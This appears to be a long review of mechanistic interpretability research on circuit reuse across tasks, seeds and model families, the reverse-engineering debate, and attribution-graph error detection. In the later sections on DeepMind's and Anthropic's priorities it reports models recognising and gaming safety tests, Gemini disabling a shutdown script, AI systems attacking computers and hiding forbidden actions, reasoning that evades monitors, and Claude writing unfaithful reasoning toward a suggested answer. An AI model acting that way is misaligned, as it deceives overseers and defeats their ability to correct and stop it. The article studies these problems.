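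The most basic check is measuring overlap with unrelated tasks, as both studies did. If the names and colours tasks share 78% of their heads, but the names and capitals tasks share almost as many, the 78% is weak evidence of a common algorithm. Comparisons between tasks with the same answer format need particular care. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out that two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no" may share only the final step of producing the answer. Likewise, the multiple-choice tasks that Li and Subramani studied had some of the most similar circuits.

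A shared part should also do the same thing in both tasks. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) identifies two ways a shared head's role might change: it may respond to different facts, or its output may affect later parts differently. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that demonstrate it with examples. On average, 73% of a task's relevant heads were the same for both kinds of prompt, and these heads also produced the same outputs. Heads that served several tasks often produced different outputs for each, so finding the same head in two circuits does not show that it does the same thing in both.

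A more demanding test is to copy an intermediate result from one task into another. Feucht and colleagues did this successfully with questions about months and ordinary sums. General-purpose machinery could not easily explain their success, because the model had to be able to use the specific value from the first task in the second.

A shared circuit should also help predict where a model succeeds. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) measures how much a model's circuit changes between subtasks, such as different kinds of arithmetic problem, and relates this to how well the model generalises. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses a circuit found separately to predict, for each problem, whether a model that can solve it in digits can also solve it in words.

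## Whether different models learn the same circuits

A circuit that works on many prompts and tasks may still exist only in the model where researchers found it. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training, points out that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small usually don't know whether it exists in a larger GPT-2, in a copy retrained from a different random starting point, or earlier in training.

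### Four meanings of "the same"

When researchers say that two models have the same circuit, they can mean any of the following:

- The same components: each head in one model has a counterpart in the same layer of the other. (The numbering of heads doesn't matter, because swapping two heads within a layer changes nothing.)
- The same functions in different places: both models have induction heads and name movers, for instance, but in different layers or numbers.
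- The same algorithm: these functions connect in the same way, so both models solve the task by the same steps.
- The same features up to a rotation: both models represent the same properties, but along different directions in the residual stream.

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. Two algorithms can also count as the same at one level of description but not at another, as the dispute over modular addition showed.

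### Retraining the same model

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the attention heads of a retrained model match those of the original. They used 26 designs similar to GPT-2, with 2 to 12 layers and 7 to 124 million parameters. They trained 50 copies of each design with up to 8 layers and 5 of each 12-layer design. Copies of a design differed only in random seed.

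To compare heads, they ran the copies on the same 100 prompts and recorded every attention pattern, the full set of weights A(i, j). Cosine similarity then shows how alike two patterns are, with 1 for a perfect match:

similarity(h, g) = average over prompts of the cosine similarity between the patterns of h and g

stability(h) = average over the other copies of the highest similarity(h, g) for any head g in the same layer

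If a head's best matches in three other copies have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its stability is 0.7.

In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The other deep designs also had their least stable heads around the middle. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores slightly but did not remove the dip. Middle-layer heads also differed most from the other heads in their own layer, which may explain part of the dip, since almost any head is a good match in a layer where all the heads are alike.

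Weight decay made the heads more stable. Bali and colleagues trained each design with two optimisers, Adam and AdamW. Unlike Adam, AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. It clearly improved stability in the deeper models and in all the models without MLP blocks, and the models predicted text about as well as they did with Adam. Some of the variation between copies therefore comes from the training method.

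The score measures where a head attends but not what it copies. In GPT-2 small, name movers and negative name movers both attend to "Mary", so they could match closely even though they have opposite effects on how likely the model is to predict that name. Two heads can also have the same best match, so the score might not fall if one copy of the model had four previous-token heads and another had one. Short prompts probably inflate the score, because the first token can attend only to itself and that entry is therefore the same for every head. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, though they attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens.

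*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differ only in random seed. All ten models pick the right name in 91% to 99% of cases. The researchers looked in each model for the smallest set of heads that could carry the answer by itself, with a success threshold of 90%. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs, and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five heads.

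Some of these differences could come from the threshold, since a head that succeeds on 91% of prompts passes and one that succeeds on 89% fails. But the best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another. Someone who studied only the first run might conclude that name picking depends on one head.

The other evidence on seeds is mixed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) covers seven runs of Pythia-410M on a copying task. Different prompts shared 10 of 22 important heads in one run, but only 2 of 30 in another. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) mentions a seed whose model reached similar accuracy with its specialised attention in a different layer.

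Copies of a model trained from different seeds can look much more alike at a coarser level. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) estimated how small changes to each head's weights affect the prediction of different kinds of token, such as numbers, spaces and repeated sequences. They then arranged the tokens on a map according to these effects. The maps from four seeds were very similar and developed in very similar ways during training. However, the model had only two layers and no MLP blocks, which leaves less room for the copies to differ.

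### Features that differ by a rotation

Two models can represent the same information along different directions. Suppose one model represents plural nouns along (1, 0) and the past tense along (0, 1), while another uses (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The second arrangement is the first turned by 90 degrees. If every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream turns with it, both models give the same outputs. (Layer normalisation can include scaling factors that break this symmetry, but one can first absorb them into the neighbouring weights.)

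McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that such rotations account for most of the difference between seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy of Pythia-70M and applied it to the activations of eight others. In most layers, it reconstructed them less well than simply guessing the average activation would have done. McCann then used a batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned each pair of models:

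R = the rotation that makes X′R as close as possible to X

Each row of X is the first model's residual stream at one token, and the same row of X′ is the second model's residual stream at that token. After this rotation, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the other models' activations. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so the models had no common set of directions before rotation.

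Good reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it may seem. McCann also studied a tiny model that processes brackets. The autoencoder scored about 98% to 99% on the rotated activations, but it also scored 94% to 98% on random noise with the same averages and correlations as real activations. The rotation may therefore mostly align the overall shape of the activations.

A better test is to check whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation was close to zero before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of the features reached a correlation above 0.5. Rotation explains a good part of the difference between seeds, but leaves a lot unexplained.

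Different copies of the bracket model don't have matching circuits. McCann aligned the copies as closely as possible, allowing for rotations and for reordered heads and neurons, but their weights still differed substantially. The effects of ablating parts of one copy correlated only moderately with the effects in another (0.52 to 0.69).

Some of the mismatch between features may come from the autoencoders. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares autoencoders trained with 96 different seeds. Their unstable features rarely reappeared across seeds, but as a group they covered much the same set of directions. Two models may therefore represent the same information even when a feature from one has no counterpart in the other.

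Other methods compare models without matching directions, for example by checking whether two models place the same inputs close together. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) uses this measure and finds that sparse features usually agree better between models than raw activations do, especially when one model processes text and the other images. Bali and colleagues used a measure that ignores rotations and found that the residual stream was more stable across seeds than the attention heads. However, they measured the heads differently, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

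### Across training and model size

The heads in a circuit can change even during a single training run. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* follows four tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each type of head appeared at about the same point in training regardless of model size. Name movers, for instance, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

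In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, another head also replaced the main head for continuing sequences such as days of the week. The model's performance on the tasks remained stable.

To see whether the algorithm had changed as well, the researchers measured three steps of the name-picking circuit: the input to the S-inhibition heads, their input to the name movers, and the effect on the answer of the name movers and of copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of repeated words. For each step, they calculated

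share = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating all the heads that could affect this step

If ablating the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and ablating the input from all earlier heads lowers it by 2.0, the S-inhibition heads' share is 60%.

Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly constant during training. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The larger Pythia models also had high shares. This is good evidence that the algorithm can stay the same when the heads that carry it out change. But a share of 50% means that other heads account for half the effect, and the measure tests only for an algorithm already known from GPT-2 small, so it could miss an additional way of reaching the answer.

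The models also differed in some details. Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads, while the larger models did. Copy-suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small by lowering the score of the right name, but helped in the Pythia models by lowering the score of the wrong name. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

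Later findings support the timing but raise doubts about how specific circuits carry over. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), a study of three billion-parameter models, found that previous-token and induction heads formed within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. The Pythia result fits this range, since 2 billion tokens is about 0.7% of its 300 billion training tokens. But across the ten runs of Pythia-160M, the number of heads that carry the answer varied widely between seeds. Some mechanisms, such as planning in the Qwen-3 models, also work well only above a certain model size.

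### Across model families

All the Pythia models share a design and training data, so their similarities may not extend to other families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B, which has a different design and training data, and with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters at a time.

Xu selected heads by the attention patterns that earlier work would predict, then mean-ablated each group. The table shows how this changed accuracy at picking the right name, in percentage points:

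| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B (normally 90.4%) | OLMo 1B (normally 87.8%) | OLMoE (normally 58.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Each model depended most on a different type of head. Pythia had heads that attended to the right name, as name movers do, but removing them did no harm. Removing them produced a 7-point gain, which is not much larger than the 2.7-point average effect of removing random heads from the same layers.

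Another task stated which cities two people lived in and asked for one person's city. Ablating the five heads in Pythia that seemed most likely to find the right city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the text and less to the cities. A head's attention pattern is therefore not enough to establish what the head contributes, even if the pattern matches a known circuit.

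Xu also tested the larger-year task and sequences such as days of the week. No two of the 12 task-model combinations depended on the same type of head to a similar degree. Xu concludes that researchers can reuse the method on a new model but have to find the circuit again.

The evidence that the models use different *algorithms* is weaker. Previous-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers are all stages of the circuit in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers there also did little damage, because backup heads took over. Something similar may happen in Pythia 1B. When Xu ablated the S-inhibition heads and name movers together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one. Pythia 1B is also in the size range of the earlier training study, where name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the circuit's last step.

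Accuracy can hide effects as well. OLMoE scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.6% of cases, but often ranked some other word above both. Removing its S-inhibition heads hardly changed its accuracy, but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of cases, whereas the original study of the name-picking circuit found 99.3% on similar sentences. This discrepancy casts doubt on Xu's claim that GPT-2 small can't do the task, though it doesn't directly affect the comparison of the three larger models. Xu also tested only one training run of each model. Since runs of the same model with different seeds can differ so much, some of the apparent differences between families may be differences between runs.

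The choice of random heads can also affect such comparisons. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which introduced Xu's method, ablated random heads from the layers with induction heads. The effect varied greatly in Pythia 1B depending on which heads were drawn, but was almost constant in OLMo 1B. The later study therefore used ten random draws for each comparison.

Another approach is to compare how tasks relate to one another within each model. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) tests each task's circuit on the other tasks and groups the tasks by the results. The groupings for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B agreed closely, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. Correlations between Llama-3.1-8B and the other models were much lower, at 0.45 to 0.59. The relationships between tasks can thus be very similar in models from different families, but this does not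 show that the models solve any one task in the same way.

### Images and text

Vision-language transformers process both images and text, so researchers can compare one model's circuits for the image and text forms of the same task. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters five tasks in both forms. One task was to count certain objects in either a picture or a list of words.

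The image and text circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. The parts that processed the question and produced the answer were still largely interchangeable, since swapping them between the two circuits hardly lowered faithfulness. Swapping the parts that processed the picture or the list lowered faithfulness to the level obtained with random components. Some of the low overlap may come from the instability of the search method.

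The models were less accurate with images than with text. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that image representations come to resemble text representations too late in the network for the model to make full use of them. They copied the image representations from later layers back into earlier ones, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about a third of the gap.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, found that features combining an object's appearance with its meaning also appear late in Gemma-3-4B, only from about layer 20 of 34 in its attribution graphs. When the researchers replaced visual features for Mars with those for Earth, the output changed to match. However, they ran these tests with transcoders in place of the MLP blocks, so the results may not hold in the original model.

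### Which claims have support

Models do not generally have the same components, and this is clear even for models with no more than 124 million parameters, at least in their middle layers. There is much better evidence that they develop the same functions in different places. Induction heads, for example, have appeared in several model families, from two-layer models to models with 13 billion parameters.

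There is good evidence that models in the GPT-2 and Pythia families, up to 2.8 billion parameters, share an algorithm for name picking. It is unclear whether the same is true of other families or most other tasks. In models with about 70 million parameters, a rotation aligns many of the features, which partly supports the claim that models share features up to a rotation. This alignment does not show that the models compute those features in the same way.

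Researchers have done very little to test whether the largest models learn the same circuits. Attribution graphs for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas look similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku and smaller open models, but this comparison covers only one type of question. The trial of *CircuitKIT* covered six model families but no model above 2.8 billion parameters. McCann notes that nobody has yet tested the rotation account above 10 billion parameters. Fitting a rotation takes only one batch of text, so the main obstacle to comparing models trained from different seeds at that size is probably the cost of training a second copy.

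## Whether full reverse engineering is a workable goal

Full reverse engineering would explain everything a model does, rather than a few chosen behaviours. Until recently, this was the main long-term aim of the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both teams have turned to narrower problems, and some outside critics think the aim was mistaken from the start. The dispute is partly about whether large models have parts that people can explain one by one, and partly about what researchers should work on if powerful AI may arrive soon.

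### Building up from small pieces

In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution, a simple process that produces intricate organisms. Biologists described one organ, cell type or chemical pathway at a time without first having a theory of the whole organism, and later researchers built on those descriptions. Descriptions of circuits might accumulate in the same way.

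For that to happen, the same parts have to recur, so that each new circuit takes less work than the last. Some parts do recur, as when GPT-2 medium uses mover heads for names, colours and capitals, or when Llama 3.1 8B uses the same MLP block to do addition with months, hours and ordinary numbers. But the neurons and features that matter most often change from one prompt to the next, which leaves less to reuse. Doctors rely on biology every day although it is far from complete, so the comparison supports studying models piece by piece more than it supports the goal of explaining everything.

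Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how closely an explanation fits a model is well defined. If so, reverse engineering has something real to find, though not necessarily a single explanation, since thousands can fit even a tiny network. Cammarata is optimistic for a more practical reason, which is that researchers can skip the difficult job of untangling features if most neurons are already readable.

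Supporters of full reverse engineering acknowledge that much is still missing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps and describes unsolved problems in each: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Researchers have no well-founded way to choose the parts, the texts that activate a part most strongly can mislead them about its role, and they sometimes present hypotheses as conclusions. The paper also covers open problems in applying the methods to practical goals, and the social and political questions that the work raises.

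The first of these gaps may be the most fundamental. *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, a pseudonymous essay by CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), argues that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a neural network consists of. The author set out to explain how circuits compete during training, but came to think it was harder to say where one circuit ends and another begins.

### The objection from complexity

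Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has criticised mechanistic interpretability for years. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that a large model is a complex system whose behaviour emerges from weak interactions among many parts. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of individual neurons.

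This analogy fits best when a model spreads its computation evenly among its parts, as the weather depends on vast numbers of molecules. But when Llama 3.1 8B adds two numbers, 28 neurons do most of the computation. At least one behaviour of a fairly large model therefore depends on a few parts with identifiable roles, though other behaviours may depend on many more.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from size. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured everything the model does, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job. This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against a long explanation that people consult in pieces, as engineers do with large programs that nobody knows in full. However,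 programmers deliberately divide their programs into modules, and nothing in ordinary training makes a model modular.

Compressed explanations also tend to lose rare cases, where AI systems are often most dangerous. The name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small supports this objection, because it matches the model's correct answers far better than its rare mistakes.

The essay's other main argument is the field's track record. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months looking for the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handle one task. The parts they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In 2021, other researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to detect one kind of sentence in one dataset and a different kind in another.

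This list is weaker evidence against circuit analysis than it first appears. Several entries concern methods that do not trace computation, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a classifier. The list also omits attribution graphs, which Anthropic had introduced less than two months earlier. The Chinchilla result is more relevant, because circuits in smaller models have also failed to transfer between versions of the same task.

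Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that represent concepts such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. They say this has made models more honest and more resistant to attack, and can remove dangerous knowledge. They also point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that studying single components reveals little.

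Self-repair, like that of the backup heads in GPT-2 small, could also explain that resilience. A pattern for honesty can also be useful without showing how the model arrives at an honest or dishonest answer.

### What circuits add to a model's answers

Circuits are worth finding largely because they can reveal things about a model that its answers don't make clear. The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model, for example, led researchers to two kinds of error that the model makes. It mistakes long nested lists for flat ones, and an unmatched bracket in a comment can also cause errors. Someone testing many lists might have noticed the first problem by chance, but would have had little reason to test for the second.

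A circuit can also show where a calculation went wrong. When Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers about months, it had often done the addition correctly, but this can't be seen from the answers alone.

A model's written reasoning can also be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it cannot compute unaided, and suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote out steps that led to 4. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to choose a value for the cosine. A simpler test, changing the suggested answer and checking whether the steps change, could raise the same suspicion, but the graph also shows how the suggestion enters the calculation.

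These cases are evidence that circuits can provide some insight into behaviour. They do not show that the approach extends to a whole model, because each took specialised work on one narrow task.

### Why DeepMind's team changed course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's team gave up reverse engineering as its main goal. They now start from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on current models that stand in for the real problems. One such task is to uncover a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. They still consider full reverse engineering "one bet among several", but think that most additional researchers would achieve more by working on proxy tasks.

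Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases. The team derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not provide a better one.

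The team had a very incomplete understanding of how Sonnet recognises a test, and did not need more. However, Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt this happened, but a better understanding of the mechanism would make it easier to rule out.

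Another of their examples did not require access to the model's internals. In a test with mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

Some of the team's reasons for the change are about timing and opportunity. They give enough weight to the possibility that human-level AI will arrive within two to five years that they particularly value work that pays off by then. Current models also show hints of scheming, along with other behaviour that researchers could once only imagine. Both would be reasons to change course even if circuit analysis were going well. Other reasons are evidence about the methods:

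- Superposition makes features hard to separate, especially when they are spread across several layers.
- Sparse autoencoders leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away. Larger ones find new concepts in what smaller ones had left out.
- Self-repair makes it hard to get clean results from interventions.
- Models now produce long chains of reasoning, hold conversations over many turns and use tools, so there is much more to explain.
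- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones.

Self-repair is the most direct problem for circuits, because ablation and patching are the main ways of testing them. Autoencoder errors affect circuits made of learned features, and the team has seen similar weaknesses in transcoders, but circuits made of heads or neurons avoid them. Cammarata disputes how much superposition there is. The last two obstacles, which concern scale and cost, make full reverse engineering less likely in the near future but do not show that existing circuits are wrong.

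The team's work on sparse autoencoders also changed how it thought progress should be measured. For much of 2024, the team tried to make the autoencoders more accurate while keeping few features active, and learned little about whether they were useful. It had also predicted that a classifier built on readable features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly wrong. The autoencoders were still good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for.

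Nanda, Engels and colleagues suspect that networks have some readable structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar point about rare cases. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Hendrycks called the team's change of direction "entirely foreseeable". The team concludes more mildly that the readable part is enough for many purposes and that more ambitious work might still succeed with time and investment.

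Another commenter, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that he might be right and think some researchers should work that way. But they argue that interpretability already attracts more curiosity-driven work than it should, because many researchers find such work the most appealing. They advise limiting open-ended exploration to around two weeks, then looking for a task that can confirm any insight.

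*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical reply, warns that tests of performance will displace research aimed at understanding. Interpretability takes a lot of work, and if it has to compete with easier methods that use only a model's outputs, only the research that beats them will survive. This is a danger if the task is, for example, to classify harmful messages. But the DeepMind team's proxy tasks also include any prediction that could turn out to be false, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user. The bracket circuit would pass such a test.

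Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai helped write both the DeepMind post and the list of open problems published 11 months earlier. The two positions are compatible, because one can agree with Sharkey and colleagues about what is missing and still doubt that filling every gap is the best use of the next few years.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the year before the announcement, it had moved towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to describe what models are thinking at different levels of abstraction.

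One reason is that people may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act that way.

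These reasons are about urgency and would apply just as much if circuit analysis worked well but took too long, so they are not evidence that it fails. DeepMind's list of obstacles is better evidence for that.

The concern about unwritten reasoning also weakens part of DeepMind's argument for simple methods. Its researchers could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown from its written reasoning, which showed what had confused the model. If future models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, investigators will have to look inside them more often, whether by circuit analysis or by other methods.

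### Explanations at different levels

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is one of Anthropic's tools for describing a model above the level of circuits. It reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one map per layer, which converts that layer's activations into readable tokens.

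Some positions add a lot of noise to this average. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations at each layer and fits a separate Jacobian to each group. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor results. In Anthropic's tests, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

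When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a lens of this kind might show "Texas" partway through the model. That could be enough for someone monitoring the model's reasoning. But the lens would not show which heads and features produced "Texas" or how they led to "Austin", and someone trying to correct a mistake might need to know that.

A higher-level description can therefore be correct but omit details needed for a particular prediction, as the abstract account of modular addition does. But sometimes the higher-level description is more useful. The fact that Llama adds months as ordinary numbers explains its mistakes with months near the end of the year better than a complete list of the neurons involved would.

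### Detecting errors from attribution graphs

Researchers at Meta tested whether attribution graphs could help with a practical problem, detecting mistakes in a model's written reasoning. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and school mathematics problems in words. Their method works as follows:

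1. They replace each MLP block in the model with a transcoder.
2. For each step of the model's reasoning, they build an attribution graph and prune it to the most influential parts.
3. They summarise the graph as a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how much influence these have and how densely they are connected. The list also includes how confident the model was in its next token.
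4. They train a classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones using these numbers.

The method assumes that incorrect computations leave different patterns in the graph from correct ones, and it does not require anyone to understand the circuit.

Zhao and colleagues compared their classifier with ten simpler methods. Five used only the model's output scores, and five used its internal activations. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, with 50 being the score for guessing.

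| Task | Best simpler method | Graphs, trained on the same task | Graphs, trained on all three tasks | Graphs, trained on one other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 58.8 | 75.9 | 65.2 | 61.6 (arithmetic), 45.8 (word problems) |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 69.6 (logic), 55.1 (word problems) |
| Word problems | 62.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 44.4 (logic), 57.0 (arithmetic) |

The graph method did better than every simpler method when it was trained on the right task. Two of the simpler methods were also classifiers trained on the model's activations, but they scored only about 53 to 56, so training alone does not explain the advantage. For arithmetic, the advantage held for expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators.

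The method transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on one task beat the best simpler method on another in only one of six cases, and did worse than guessing in two. Mistakes in logic and in word problems evidently look different in the graphs. Training on all three tasks mostly solved this problem, but the results do not show that the classifier could detect mistakes in a kind of reasoning it was not trained on.

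Even on a familiar task, the classifier would raise many false alarms. If its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the mistakes, it also flags 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and about 80% in the other two tasks. Only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong, so out of 10,000 steps the classifier would catch 19 of the 20 mistakes but also flag about 7,900 correct steps.

It is also unclear how much the shape of the graph contributes. The arithmetic score fell only from 92.5 to 90.9 without the measures of how the nodes are connected, but to 88.3 without the measures of how active and influential the features were. Most of the useful information may therefore be in the features rather than in the paths between them, though the two kinds of measure probably overlap.

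Zhao and colleagues used a graph to correct a model's arithmetic mistake. The model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early and got 105. The graph contained a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and got the right answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that had not been active enough.

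These corrections show that the features influenced the answers, at least in the model with transcoders. They are weaker evidence about why the mistake happened. A feature in the last layer can affect only the output scores, so suppressing it mainly makes the model less likely to write a multiplication next. Something earlier in the network must have activated the feature at the wrong time.

Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for routine use and present it as a way to study errors. They did not compare it with asking a stronger model to read each step, although they labelled the word problems that way, with people checking many of the labels. Reading the text will probably remain the better choice when a stronger model is available and the reasoning is written out. The graph method would be more valuable when no stronger model is available or much of the reasoning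 is unwritten, but the study did not test either case.
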